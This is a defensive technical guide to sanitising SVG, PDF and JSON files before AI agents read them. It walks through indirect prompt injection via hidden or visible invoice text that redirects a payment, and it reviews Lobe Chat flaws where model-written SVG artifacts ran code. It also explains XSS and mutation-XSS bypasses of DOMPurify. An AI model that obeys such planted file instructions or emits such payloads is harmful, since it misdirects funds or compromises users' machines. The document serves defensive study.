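# Sanitising SVG, PDF and JSON content for AI agents

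## What an AI agent reads when it opens an SVG, PDF or JSON file

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to read files, send mail or run code. Many of the files it reads come from people its user has never met, such as invoices from suppliers, CVs from applicants, and drawings and data records from websites. Sanitising a file means removing or rewriting parts of it before a program, a person or a model uses it. The practice is older than language models, because browsers and document viewers can run code in a file. Agents add a second reason to sanitise files, because a language model may follow instructions written in ordinary sentences, including sentences that a person viewing the file would not see.

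SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) files store drawings, PDF files store pages, and JSON (JavaScript Object Notation) files store data records. All three can contain the same text, but each format stores it differently, which affects what a sanitising program can find and remove.

### One invoice, three files

Suppose a small firm uses an agent to check invoices and prepare payments, and a paper supplier bills the firm 480 euros. The invoice has three lines: its number, the total, and a request to quote the number when paying.

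The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes the standards for the web, describes SVG as a language for two-dimensional graphics in XML, a notation of nested, named elements. According to W3C's *SVG 2* (2014), a draft of the standard, a drawing can contain shapes, images and text. The invoice needs only text:

```xml
<svg xmlns="http://www.w3.org/2000/svg" viewBox="0 0 600 800">
  <text x="40" y="60">Invoice 1047</text>
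  <text x="40" y="100">Total due: 480.00 EUR</text>
  <text x="40" y="140">Quote the invoice number when you pay.</text>
</svg>
```

An SVG file stores its words as plain characters between tags, so any program that opens the file as text will find them. A browser draws each line of text at its coordinates. Under W3C's *Chapter 11*, the part of the standard on text, browsers paint, clip and mask a text element as they would a rectangle, so the file can contain words that don't appear in the picture.

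A PDF is a set of numbered objects that point to one another. Two of them matter here, the page and the stream of drawing commands for it:

```
3 0 obj
<< /Type /Page /Parent 2 0 R /MediaBox [0 0 612 792]
   /Contents 4 0 R /Resources << /Font << /F1 5 0 R >> >> >>
endobj
4 0 obj
<< /Length 132 >>
stream
BT
/F1 12 Tf
40 740 Td
(Invoice 1047) Tj
0 -20 Td
(Total due: 480.00 EUR) Tj
0 -20 Td
(Quote the invoice number when you pay.) Tj
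ET
endstream
endobj
```

This has the same basic structure as a small "Hello, world!" test file from PDFium, the PDF engine in Google's Chrome browser. The entry `/Contents 4 0 R` points to object 4, which contains commands explained in the PDF Reference under *Organization and Use of Fonts*: `BT` begins a text object, `Tf` chooses a font and size, `Td` sets a position, `Tj` paints the shapes for a string of characters, and `ET` ends the object. Nothing in these commands marks the second string as a total. The viewer only places the shapes on the page, which a person then recognises as an invoice.

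The character shapes in a PDF come from the font, which is a separate object. The PDF Association's *PDF Operators CheatSheet* (2023) describes each shape in a Type 3 font as a small stream of drawing commands. PDF does not require the shape on the page to match the character in the string.

The JSON record is the plainest of the three:

```json
{
  "invoice_number": "1047",
  "total_due": 480.00,
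  "currency": "EUR",
  "note": "Quote the invoice number when you pay."
}
```

Bray's (2017) standard, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, allows strings, numbers, true and false, null, lists, and objects made of name/value pairs. A program can require `total_due` to be a number, which leaves little room for misuse of that field. But the note is a string, which can contain any sequence of Unicode characters, including invisible ones. JSON also doesn't define how a record looks on screen, so a person sees only what another program displays and may never see the note.

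### From file to payment

On its way to a payment the invoice goes through six steps, and a defender can intervene at each of them.

1. *Fetch.* The agent takes the file from an inbox, a web address or a tool result (the data that a tool returns to the agent). A mail gateway can refuse a file type here, or clean the file before anything opens it.
2. *Parse.* A program turns the bytes into elements, objects or fields. Most structural cleaning belongs at this step, because the structure is still there: a sanitiser can keep an allowlist of permitted elements and drop the rest.
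3. *Extract or render.* The program pulls out the stored characters, draws the page as an image, or does both. A defender can compare the two, or throw one of them away.
4. *Place in context.* The application joins the result to the user's request and its own instructions, and the model reads all of it. Filters on wording work here, as do labels that mark the invoice as data.
5. *Act.* The model asks for a tool call, such as a bank transfer. It is too late to clean the file, but ordinary software can still refuse the call or ask a person to approve it.
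6. *Display.* The application shows an answer, perhaps with the drawing inside it. If a browser now receives the original SVG, any code in the file gets its chance to run, however harmlessly the model read it two steps earlier. The answer needs cleaning of its own.

The third step determines what the model receives. Text extraction reads the characters stored in the file, regardless of how the page looks, while rendering draws the file as a person would see it. Both give the same content for the invoice with no hidden text. They differ when a file contains hidden text, such as white letters on a white page, which extraction returns but a reader does not see.

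Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) point out in *CrackedPDFs* that flattening a PDF to text can also discard the coordinates, rendering modes and font data that would show that a sentence was never visible. A filter that runs after this step receives only the text. Murray (2025) argues in *PhantomLint* that a method that looks only at text cannot, by definition, tell a document with visible instructions from one with hidden instructions. His tool renders the page and reads the image with OCR (optical character recognition) for comparison.

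Extractors also differ in which characters they return from the same file. Murray put text outside a page's MediaBox, the rectangle that sets the extent of the page. The text reached ChatGPT, although the common tool pdftotext did not return it. If a firm checks its invoices with one extractor and then gives the original files to a model that uses another, the check can miss text that the model receives.

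The large providers mostly give the model an image of each PDF page along with the extracted text. Anthropic's *PDF support* describes this process for the company's API. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same combination, with a setting for image detail; the extracted text is included whatever the setting. Neither description includes a step that compares the text with the image. A hidden line in the invoice would therefore reach the model in the extracted text, and the model would have to notice that the line is missing from the image.

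An agent sometimes receives a document's text without images of its pages. According to Anthropic's *What kinds of documents can I upload to Claude?*, Claude can analyse PDFs uploaded to its app visually if they have up to 100 pages, but gets only the text of those with 101 to 1,000 pages. A sender can therefore choose which treatment a PDF receives by changing its length. Formats other than PDF are generally read as text only. Google's *Document understanding* states that Gemini models read such files as normal text, without charts or formatting. OpenAI's interface treats JSON, XML and HTML files the same way.

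OpenAI's list of accepted file types does not include `.svg`. A developer who wants a model to read the SVG invoice through that interface has to send either its source as text or a rendered image. The source includes comments and text that no browser would draw, which are missing from the image.

### Code that runs and text that a model follows

Software may execute the file's active content, meaning anything in it that makes software act. SVG files can contain event handlers, which are attributes holding code that runs when something happens. Under a W3C draft, browsers always interpret these attributes as script. W3C's *Chapter 15*, on scripting, lists an event that occurs when an external element fails to load, so an image with a deliberately broken address is enough to trigger it. If the drawing sits inside a page or app that the user trusts, the code may run with that page's access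 to the user's data, which is cross-site scripting (XSS). PDFs can also contain scripts, as well as actions that a viewer performs when it opens the file.

JSON has no syntax for code, but programmers have sometimes executed it as JavaScript. An older O'Reilly book for web developers describes passing JSON text to `eval()`, a JavaScript function that executes whatever it receives, and warns that this can lead to cross-site scripting (XSS). A proper parser avoids the problem because it returns values without executing anything.

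Someone could replace the invoice's third line with a notice that the supplier has moved to another bank, giving a new account number and requesting payment there without checking with anyone. Accounts clerks get letters like this too, and some of them send the money.

Even a perfect script remover would leave that sentence in place. In the SVG it sits in a text element, just like the total. In the PDF the same `Tj` command paints both, and in the JSON record the sentence is a valid string in a field meant for notes. A script remover removes only the parts of a file that make software act, and this sentence doesn't. It matters only to a reader that can understand it and act on it, such as the agent. Deleting all the text would remove the danger, but it would also remove the invoice's contents.

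A model can also read the source of an event handler without running it. The handler becomes dangerous when the agent displays the drawing or copies the code to a place where a program executes it. An application that both reads and displays strangers' files therefore needs a defence against each of the two dangers, and success against one doesn't show that the application is safe from the other.

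### Why the model has no firm line between data and instructions

The altered invoice is an example of indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than a model's user or operator puts instructions in content the model reads. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for* and tried the attack on real products. They found that text on a web page could steer the Bing Chat sidebar even when it was invisible to the user. They also distinguished passive delivery, where the text stays on a page until a search retrieves it, from active delivery, such as sending it by email.

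Passive delivery may fail because the agent never retrieves the hostile text. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) objects that earlier tests often left open whether a natural query would retrieve it. An invoice avoids this problem because the sender mails it to the firm and the agent's job is to read it. The same paper cites EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), in which a poisoned email could extract sensitive data with no action by the user.

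*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) gives a more recent definition, in which the instruction influences the agent although its source has no legitimate authority to direct it. This is more useful than looking for commands, since legitimate invoices contain many of them. The agent should probably follow the command "Quote the invoice number when you pay", because doing so serves the task that its user set. The line about the new bank account may be phrased as a polite statement of fact. The two differ in whether the source is deciding where the firm's money goes without the authority to do so, which the agent can't determine from grammar.

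Databases once had a similar problem. In SQL, the usual language for database queries, careless programs used to paste a visitor's input into the text of a query, and an attacker could write input that the database executed as part of the command. This is SQL injection, and it has a real cure. The program sends the query with a gap in it, and sends the value separately:

```sql
SELECT total_due FROM invoices WHERE supplier = ?
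```

The question mark can only stand for a value. If a visitor types a whole SQL command as the supplier's name, the database looks for a supplier with that name and finds none.

A language model receives one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts what comes next. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) shows a typical layout, in which a trusted prompt is followed by the label "Data" and then the untrusted text. The label helps, but it is only more text. A JSON parser treats the quotation marks around the note as a hard boundary, so no correctly encoded wording inside them can change the total. Once the application writes the record into the model's context, those quotation marks are tokens like the rest. Chat models do have reserved markers for who is speaking, and developers can strip these from incoming files. But models only learn to follow the markers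 through training, and no parser enforces them.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed the way SQL injection can be. He bases this on how models work, without reporting an experiment, and presents it as likely rather than certain. He accepts that marking data and training models to give it less weight can make attacks harder, but he is warier of blocking known phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase. His main advice is to limit what the system can do. He recommends a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes a party's information, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the agent in the invoice example could read the letter and draft a payment, but the account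 number would come from the firm's own supplier records. The model would still read the sentence about the new bank, but it could not change where the money goes.

### Three questions for any cleaning step

"Sanitised" can mean that a program deleted scripts, metadata, invisible characters, or every string that resembled a command. Only the last of these applies to the sentence about the bank in the altered invoice.

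After sanitising, the browser, the person and the model may each receive a different version of the file. Converting the SVG invoice to an image removes the event handlers that the browser could run and the hidden text that the model could read. A visible sentence about a new account remains, and both a person and a model with vision can still read it.

The strength of the evidence for a defence depends on how it was tested and what the test measured. A developer may have tried a handful of known files, run thousands of generated ones, or invited attackers who knew how the defence worked and could adapt. The test may have measured whether a string was removed from the file, whether a detector raised an alarm, or whether an agent given the file made the payment. The firm cares about the payment, and a good result on either of the other two measures does not show that the agent won't make it.

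## SVG drawings inserted into the page: Lobe Chat and ChatGPT

Chat apps usually show a model's answers in a browser or in a desktop window with a browser engine, and either can run active content in an SVG drawing. Two flaw reports from 2025 describe how Lobe Chat and ChatGPT took SVG source from a model's reply and drew it inside the conversation page. In Lobe Chat, this was enough to start a program on the user's computer.

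### What an SVG can carry besides shapes

The simplest active content in an SVG is a script element, which contains JavaScript. Grida's *Untrusted SVG rendering*, a survey from the makers of a drawing editor, notes that some event handlers run when an animation begins, without a click. An SVG can also contain a link whose address starts with `javascript:`, and clicking it runs the rest of the address as code.

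W3C's *Embedded Content* allows an SVG drawing to include material in another language through the `foreignObject` element. That language is usually HTML, so the drawing can contain nearly anything a web page can, including frames and images with their own event handlers.

Animation is harder to filter because SVG elements can change another element's attributes over time, including a link's address, without any script. PortSwigger (2020), a web security company, published an example in which an animation gave a link an address that runs a script and used timing settings to keep it there. A filter that inspects only the link would miss this. RustSec's 2026 advisory, *XSS in ammonia via SVG animate and set animation tags*, describes a sanitiser for the Rust programming language that still did not check the addresses an animation would write into a link. The flaw could be exploited only if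 the application had explicitly allowed animation elements and the user clicked the link.

Finally, a drawing can refer to outside files, such as a picture, a stylesheet or part of another SVG. When the drawing requests a picture, the owner of the picture's server learns that someone has opened the drawing, and the requested address can contain data sent to that server. Part of another SVG can bring in any of the active content above, which a program misses if it checks only the first file.

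### The same drawing in an image element

A web page can show the invoice drawing by pointing to it:

```html
<img src="invoice.svg" alt="Invoice 1047">
```

Or it can contain the SVG source itself, between its own paragraphs. The two look the same to a reader, but browsers treat them very differently. W3C's *Conformance Criteria*, the part of the SVG standard on how software should process a drawing, defines several modes. A drawing inserted into a page gets the same mode as the page, which for an ordinary web page means no restrictions. A drawing in an image element gets a mode called "secure animated", in which it may move but can't run scripts, fetch outside files or respond to the user. For an ordinary page the modes work out like this:

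| How the page shows the drawing | Scripts run | Outside files load | Links in the drawing work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source inserted into the page | yes | yes | yes |
| `object` element, or `iframe` without a sandbox | yes | yes | yes |
| `iframe` with an empty `sandbox` attribute | no | yes | yes |
| `img` element | no | no | no |

The image element is useful to a defender because the browser runs no scripts in an SVG loaded through it, whatever the file contains. A sanitiser, by contrast, has to recognise each dangerous construct, or at least each safe one.

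The restriction works only if the browser implements it correctly, though. W3C expects, but does not require, HTML's image element to use this mode, because another standard governs HTML. *SVG Integration* (2025), a W3C editor's draft, says that drawings in an `img` element must have scripting disabled, but only in a non-binding introduction. Firefox let SVG images load files from other domains until a patch recorded in Mozilla's *SVG-as-an-image can load resources from other domains* blocked all such loads.

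The protection also ends when someone opens the drawing outside the image element. Willison (2024), in *Mastodon discussion about sandboxing SVG data*, built a demonstration page with an SVG that contained a script. The browser ignored the script inside the image element but ran it when he opened the same image in a new tab. Because his drawing was embedded in the page as data, the browser should not treat it as part of the site, even in the new tab. If a drawing were stored at an address on the app's own site, the browser would treat it as part of that site once someone opened it directly.

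### From outside text to a running program in Lobe Chat

Lobe Chat is an open-source chat app that works with many language models. In September 2025, GitHub's security advisory *GHSA-M79R-R765-5F9J* (2025) described a flaw that Zhengyu Liu and Jianjia Yu had found in the app. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-59417 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

1. *Outside text reaches the conversation.* It can come from a web page, a tool result or a hostile server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard by which agents call outside tools. The text leads the model to include a particular block in its reply.
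2. *The reply contains an artifact.* Lobe Chat gives this name to a block between special tags, which the app displays as a separate item instead of as text. A label on the block states its type, in this case SVG.
3. *The app inserts the drawing.* The component for SVG artifacts passed the source to `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`, a feature of the web framework React. React normally turns markup in a string into harmless characters. This feature skips that protection, and its name is meant as a warning.
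4. *An event handler runs.* The demonstration drawing contained an image that could not load, which set off its handler. Browsers don't execute script elements that arrive by this kind of insertion, but they do execute event handlers, so removing script elements alone would have changed nothing.
5. *The code calls the desktop app.* Lobe Chat's desktop version uses Electron, a framework that builds desktop programs out of web pages. A display process shows the page, and a main process with wider access to the computer performs jobs for it. One of those jobs was to open links. The main process handed any address it received to the operating system unchecked, and an address can point to a program on the user's disk. The operating system then starts that program.

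Steps 3 and 4 are cross-site scripting. Step 5 turns it into remote code execution, which lets an outsider run code on the machine itself. The demonstration opened the calculator, a customary and harmless way to prove that the code ran.

Liu and Yu typed a message into the chat asking the model to repeat the artifact exactly, so they did not demonstrate the first step. Their test proves that the app mishandled the reply, but does not show how often a hostile web page would get a model to write such an artifact. The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2025-59417 Detail*, lists web pages, MCP servers and tools as possible routes but gives no success rates. Greshake and colleagues had already used a web page to steer a commercial assistant, so the missing step is plausible, though its reliability probably varies a good deal between models.

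Version 1.129.4 fixed the flaw. The patch code quoted in SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-59417* passes each SVG through DOMPurify, an allowlist-based sanitiser, before the app inserts it. The quoted code does not change the function that opened programs.

### Two more routes through the same app

In January 2026 GitHub's *GHSA-4gpc-rhpj-9443* (2026) described almost the same attack through a different kind of artifact, diagrams written in Mermaid notation. The library that draws these diagrams accepts HTML in their labels. Lobe Chat passed the model's text to the library without sanitising it, so an event handler in a label ran just as the one in the SVG had. The flaw was present up to version 1.143.2, well after the SVG fix.

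A third advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-XQ4X-622M-Q8FQ* (2026), followed in May. An AI agent found the flaw, and a person verified it. The app displayed an artifact as HTML whenever its type label wasn't on the app's list, so an attacker only had to invent a type. This time the code could reach a function that ran any system command with the user's privileges.

The SVG patch blocked only one of several ways to attack the component. In all three cases, text from the model determined how the app would display that text, and the display process could call powerful functions. A safer design would show any unrecognised type as plain text. That would have stopped the third attack, although Mermaid would still have needed its own fix.

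Severity scores are a poor guide to these flaws. GitHub gave the SVG flaw 6.8 out of 10 and the Mermaid flaw 9.6, although both let an attacker run code on the user's computer. GitHub used different versions of the scoring system and rated the SVG attack as harder to carry out.

### What the ChatGPT record supports

ChatGPT also drew SVG from its replies inline instead of showing the source as text in a code block. According to MITRE's catalogue entry *CVE-2025-43714* (2025), it did so through 30 March 2025, and this made HTML injection possible in most modern browsers.

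HTML injection means that someone else's markup becomes part of the page. It can add a false notice or a misleading link, for example, which a user may trust because it appears inside a familiar product. In cross-site scripting, the added markup also runs code. The entry describes only HTML injection, and nothing in it suggests that a drawing could execute a script in ChatGPT, let alone start a program. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added a medium score of 6.5, with low effects on confidentiality and integrity, and listed no known exploitation as of May 2025.

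The two apps displayed SVG drawings in a similar way, but the recorded consequences were very different. This is partly because a website in a browser tab can't normally start programs on the computer, whereas Lobe Chat's desktop page could start them through the app's main process.

### Cleaning the reply as well as the file

Sanitising every SVG that enters an app may not make it safe, because the model can also write SVG itself. For example, a supplier's web page could contain only a plain-English request for a chart with certain features. An input filter for SVG would find nothing to clean, and the model could then write the SVG that appears on the screen.

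The May 2026 attack is a clearer example because its demonstration involved no hostile document. The user had connected Lobe Chat to a server that posed as a model provider and answered every message with the same prepared reply, so only a check on the reply could have caught the attack. The server sent its text in ten-character pieces to imitate how models stream their answers. A filter that examined each piece separately could miss a tag split across several, so the check has to run on the assembled artifact, just before the app displays it.

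Input cleaning is still useful because it can remove hidden text before the model reads it. But for active content, the app should treat a model's reply like an upload from a stranger, because the reply may include something dangerous that the model copied by mistake.

### Isolating what the app displays

Showing the source as text is the simplest fix, and the ChatGPT entry mentions it as the alternative. The app must convert the angle brackets into ordinary characters so that the browser has no markup to act on. The drawback is that users who ask for a drawing see XML instead. Dify, a platform for building AI apps, took a similarly drastic approach to fixing cross-site scripting in its own SVG display by switching off the component that drew the images.

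An image element seems the better default for most chat apps. It would have stopped the handler in Lobe Chat's SVG flaw from running, whatever its name or position in the drawing. However, users can't click on parts of the drawing or select its text, and any font or picture stored elsewhere won't appear, with no warning.

If the drawing has to respond to clicks, the app can put it in a sandboxed frame, a separate document inside the page with restrictions that the browser enforces. If the `sandbox` attribute is empty, the frame runs no scripts and the browser treats it as a different site from the page around it. Developers often add permissions back. Grida warns against letting framed content from the app's own site both run scripts and keep that site's identity, because the content can then remove its own sandbox. A frame without these restrictions gives the app little protection. In the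 May 2026 attack, the code reached the desktop functions through the parent window, which suggests that Lobe Chat was already displaying the HTML in a frame that failed to isolate it from the app.

A content security policy is a set of rules, sent with a page, that controls which scripts the browser may run. A strict policy allows scripts only from the app's own files, so it blocks inline event handlers and `javascript:` links even when a sanitiser has missed them. However, apps sometimes need to allow inline scripts for unrelated reasons, and that exception lets an attacker's handlers run again. Script rules also don't stop injected HTML that contains no scripts, such as a false notice. The policy therefore works well as a second layer behind an image element or a sanitiser, but not as a replacement for either.

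These four measures try to prevent hostile code from running. Reducing the privileges of the display process limits the damage if they fail. Electron's security checklist advises against passing untrusted content to the function that opened the calculator in Lobe Chat. If the main process had accepted only ordinary web addresses, the same attack could have opened a web page but not a program on the disk. The checklist also recommends checking which page sent each request to the main process, but this would not have helped against the SVG flaw because the attacker's code ran in the app's own page.

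Lobe Chat could not simply delete the command-running function in the third advisory, because its agent needs such a function to run commands for the user. It could require the user's approval for each command, but the main process would have to show the request in a separate window, because code running in the chat page can click any approval button on that page.

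## Cleaning an SVG with DOMPurify: what goes and what stays

Lobe Chat's developers fixed its SVG display by running each drawing through DOMPurify, a free library from the security firm Cure53 that cleans HTML, SVG and MathML (a notation for formulas). Cure53 describes it in the project's README, *DOMPurify*, as an XSS sanitiser, so its job is to stop code from running in a page. Most of the text in a drawing, visible or hidden, can't run, so DOMPurify mostly leaves it alone.

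### From markup to a tree and back

DOMPurify uses the browser's own parser instead of bringing one along. It cleans a drawing in five steps.

1. *Parse.* The browser turns the string into a tree of elements, attributes and pieces of text. This happens in a separate document where scripts don't run.
2. *Walk.* DOMPurify visits every item in the tree.
3. *Check the element.* If an element's name isn't on the allowlist, DOMPurify removes the element but usually keeps its content, which moves up to take its place. The source code of DOMPurify names about two dozen exceptions whose content goes as well, including `script`, `style`, `title` and `foreignObject`.
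4. *Check the attributes.* An attribute's name has to be on a list too, which is how event handlers disappear. If the attribute contains an address, the address may be relative or may start with one of a few permitted schemes, such as `https:`, `mailto:` or `tel:`. The scheme `javascript:` is not among them.
5. *Write out.* DOMPurify turns what is left of the tree back into a string, which the app can insert into its page.

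One of Cure53's samples shows the effect of parsing markup into a tree and writing it back out. The input `<TABLE><tr><td>HELLO</tr></TABL>` has a misspelt closing tag and an unclosed cell. The output is `<table><tbody><tr><td>HELLO</td></tr></tbody></table>`, which is how the browser parsed the input. The app receives markup in a regular form, whatever the sender typed.

An agent that reads invoices from an inbox probably cleans them on a server, where there is no browser. DOMPurify then needs a substitute for the browser, usually a library called jsdom, and its safety depends on that substitute. Cure53 warns that bugs in old versions of jsdom let scripts through even when DOMPurify works correctly, and advises against an alternative called happy-dom. In Internet Explorer, current versions of DOMPurify return the input unchanged, so an app that has to support that browser must check DOMPurify's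 `isSupported` property first.

### Why searching for scripts fails

DOMPurify checks addresses after the parser has decoded them, so it works with the same value as the browser. Searching the file's text for script tags and handler names and deleting them would not be enough, because browsers accept disguised versions of dangerous code. Another of Cure53's samples contains a `javascript:` address with a capital letter in the middle and an encoded tab character between two letters. A text search for the word finds nothing, but the browser decodes the tab, ignores it and recognises the scheme.

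Deleting a forbidden word can also leave a new copy of it behind. If someone puts the word in the middle of another copy, deleting the inner copy joins the two halves of the outer one. The cleaner could repeat the search until nothing changes, but it would still have to match every spelling that a browser accepts.

Parsing an SVG isn't enough to make it safe. Miggo's *CVE-2023-22461* quotes the code of an SVG cleaner that parsed the drawing but looked only for script elements and attributes starting with "on". It missed links to `javascript:` addresses, and it missed HTML inside `foreignObject`, which could run code without a click. The quoted code also checked attributes only on the outermost element. A blocklist like this works only if its author thinks of every dangerous construct in SVG. An allowlist cleaner removes everything that isn't on its list, including constructs nobody thought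 of.

### What is on the SVG list

DOMPurify's default allowlist includes more than forty SVG elements. Most of them draw something or help to draw it, such as shapes, gradients, groups, images, text and links. The project keeps a separate list of SVG elements that it recognises but disallows by default, including `script`, `foreignObject`, `animate`, `set` and `use`. Many ordinary drawings repeat an icon with `use`, which draws a copy of another element, so sanitising them leaves pieces missing.

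DOMPurify's list keeps the animation elements `animateMotion`, `animateTransform` and the obsolete `animateColor`, although Grida reports that DOMPurify strips all of SVG's animation elements. These three move, turn or recolour shapes, so they are poorly suited to rewriting a link's address, but they can move text into or out of view.

Much of the risk comes from elements that developers add to the list. An app that needs animation might allow `animate`. If an animation targets a link's address, DOMPurify drops the attribute that names the target. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Dompurify package* includes a 2026 flaw in which this check failed when the app used the parser for XHTML, a stricter, XML-based form of HTML. That parser preserves capital letters, but the check compared the attribute's name with an all-lowercase version. The configuration is unusual, but a developer who handles SVG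 could plausibly choose that parser because SVG is itself XML.

The default allowlist can also contain mistakes. In May 2026, version 3.4.4 added a new HTML element, `selectedcontent`, as NewReleases' *npm dompurify 3.4.4* records. The addition opened a way around the sanitiser, and the project had to publish a security release to close it, according to the release notes copied in fatihky's *Compare Versions*. Browsers keep adding elements, and the maintainers have to judge whether each one is safe to allow. An app that never updates DOMPurify doesn't get their corrections.

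### When a browser parses the clean text again

DOMPurify normally returns a string, so the browser parses it again when the app inserts it. The string is safe only if the second parse produces the same tree as the first. In mutation XSS, the two trees differ, and markup that was harmless in the tree DOMPurify checked turns into code that runs.

HTML can change in this way without any attack. Securitum's *mutation xss via namespace confusion dompurify*, an analysis of an older flaw, takes this example from the HTML standard:

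```html
<form id="outer"><div></form><form id="inner"><input>
```

HTML forbids a form inside a form, so the parser records whether a form is open. Here the early closing tag clears that record while the `div` is still open, and the parser places the inner form inside the outer one. When a program writes this tree out as text, the early closing tag is gone. Nothing clears the record before the second opening form tag on the next parse, so the parser ignores that tag and one form disappears, even though nobody edited the text. An attacker looks for a similar change that produces an event handler.

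Three advisories published in March 2026 concern a simpler version of the problem. Inside some HTML elements, such as `textarea`, the browser treats quotation marks and angle brackets as ordinary text until it reaches the element's closing tag. Suppose a drawing has an attribute whose value contains the text `</textarea>`. DOMPurify leaves that text in place because it has no effect inside a quoted value. If the app then puts the cleaned string between `textarea` tags and parses it again, the quotation marks no longer mark it as part of a value. The closing tag ends the text area early, and the browser treats the rest of the attribute as markup.

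DOMPurify checks attribute values for closing tags, but its pattern missed some elements. OSV's *CVE-2025-15599* (2026), a record in a public database of open-source flaws, covers the missing `textarea`. NVD's *CVE-2026-0540 Detail* covers five more elements. OSV's *GHSA-h8r8-wccr-v5f2* (2026) lists the same five plus `script`, and probably describes much the same flaw. *DOMPurify mXSS via Re-Contextualization*, the advisory from the Fluid Attacks researchers who reported it, gives a narrower range of affected versions.

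| Advisory | Affected versions | Fix | Attack works if the app puts cleaned text inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-15599 | 3.1.3 to 3.2.6 and 2.5.3 to 2.5.8 | 3.2.7 | `textarea` |
| CVE-2026-0540 | 3.1.3 to 3.3.1 and 2.5.3 to 2.5.8 | a code change after 3.3.1 | `noscript`, `xmp`, `noembed`, `noframes`, `iframe` |
| GHSA-h8r8-wccr-v5f2 | 3.1.3 to 3.3.1 (Fluid Attacks), or everything before 3.3.2 (OSV) | 3.3.2 | the same five, and `script` |

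The `textarea` flaw may still be present in the latest release of the older 2.x branch. OSV lists the branch as never patched, but it also lists 2.5.8 as the last affected version, and Cure53 has since released 2.5.9. A team that still depends on 2.x should test 2.5.9 before trusting it.

This problem is not specific to SVG. The demonstration that OSV reproduces uses an ordinary HTML image, and the same cleaned text was harmless inside a plain `div`, which is roughly where a chat app would put a drawing. The danger comes from reusing the text somewhere else. For example, a chat app might build a "view source" panel by joining an opening `textarea` tag, the cleaned invoice and a closing tag. With an affected version of DOMPurify, a supplier could attack that panel through an attribute of the drawing, even though the drawing itself displayed safely.

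The remedies in the advisory apply to any sanitiser. An app should clean markup as late as possible, for the place where it will appear, and should not insert the result into more markup. The app can fill the source panel without markup by creating the text area first and then setting its text. DOMPurify can return the DOM tree instead of a string, which avoids a second parse.

Browser makers are trying to remove the mismatch by building a sanitiser into the browser. W3C's draft *HTML Sanitizer API* calls DOMPurify's general approach fragile because the parsing functions available to web pages don't always match what the browser does when it displays the result. Cure53 says DOMPurify inspired the new interface, which many browsers already include. By default, DOMPurify keeps `data-` attributes, where strangers can leave text that an agent might read, but the built-in sanitiser removes them,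 according to MDN's *Default sanitizer configuration*.

### The invoice, line by line

The invoice drawing can now go through DOMPurify with its default settings. This version has a harmless marker sentence in ten places, and the drawer number identifies each place:

```xml
<svg xmlns="http://www.w3.org/2000/svg" viewBox="0 0 600 800"
     aria-label="The stapler is in drawer 1.">
  <!-- The stapler is in drawer 2. -->
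  <title>The stapler is in drawer 3.</title>
  <desc>The stapler is in drawer 4.</desc>
  <metadata>The stapler is in drawer 5.</metadata>
  <script>/* The stapler is in drawer 6. */</script>
  <image href="https://paper.example/logo.png" width="80" height="40" />
  <text x="40" y="60" onclick="/* The stapler is in drawer 7. */">Invoice 1047</text>
  <text x="40" y="100">Total due: 480.00 EUR</text>
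  <text x="40" y="140">Quote the invoice number when you pay.</text>
  <text x="-900" y="180">The stapler is in drawer 8.</text>
  <text x="40" y="220" opacity="0">The stapler is in drawer 9.</text>
  <text x="40" y="260" font-size="0.1">The stapler is in drawer 10.</text>
</svg>
```

DOMPurify's default lists lead to these results:

| Part of the drawing | After cleaning | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|
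| Accessibility label (drawer 1) | stays | nothing, though a screen reader may read it aloud |
| Comment (drawer 2) | goes | nothing |
| `title` (drawer 3) | stays | at most a small label when the pointer rests on the drawing |
| `desc` (drawer 4) | stays | nothing, though a screen reader may read it aloud |
| `metadata` (drawer 5) | stays | nothing |
| Script (drawer 6) | goes, with its content | nothing |
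| Supplier's logo | stays, with its address | the logo |
| Click handler (drawer 7) | goes, but "Invoice 1047" stays | the invoice number |
| Total and payment request | stay | both lines |
| Text left of the drawing area (drawer 8) | stays | nothing |
| Fully transparent text (drawer 9) | stays | nothing |
| Text a tenth of a unit high (drawer 10) | stays | nothing, or a speck |

DOMPurify keeps seven of the ten sentences. It removes the script and the handler because they could run code, and the comment because its allowlist includes text but not comments. Readers can repeat the test by pasting the drawing into Cure53's *DOMPurify Demo*, which shows the cleaned markup and the parts removed.

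DOMPurify accepts the logo's address because it starts with `https:`, so the supplier's server can still record when a browser draws the cleaned invoice inside a page.

DOMPurify is working as intended here, because a sentence about a stapler can't run in a browser. Other code-focused cleaners behave similarly. Salesforce's *SVG Allowlist for Lightning Web Security*, which governs drawings in components on the company's platform, also allows `title`, `desc` and `text`, but not `metadata`. Salesforce tells developers that they are responsible for checking any text a user enters. An agent's developer who sees "sanitised with DOMPurify" in a design document can conclude only that someone has dealt with the code.

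### A second pass for the model

After DOMPurify, the SVG needs another round of cleaning before an agent's model reads it. The developer can delete the text that is never drawn, work out which of the remaining text is visible and delete the rest, or give the model only the visible text. Each option removes more than the one before and takes more work.

*Deleting text that isn't drawn.* The descriptive elements are easy to list. Chromium's source code includes a copy of SVGO, a program that shrinks SVG files, which groups `desc`, `metadata` and `title` together as descriptive. DOMPurify can remove all three, along with accessibility labels and `data-` attributes:

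```js
const forModel = DOMPurify.sanitize(drawing, {
  USE_PROFILES: { svg: true },
  FORBID_TAGS: ['title', 'desc', 'metadata'],
  ADD_FORBID_CONTENTS: ['metadata'],
  ALLOW_ARIA_ATTR: false,
  ALLOW_DATA_ATTR: false
});
```

DOMPurify keeps the content of a removed element unless that element is on its list of exceptions, which includes `title` and `desc` but not `metadata`. The fourth line is easy to forget, but without it DOMPurify would remove the `metadata` tags and leave the sentence about drawer 5 as loose text in the drawing. A browser wouldn't display the text there, but a model reading the source would still receive it.

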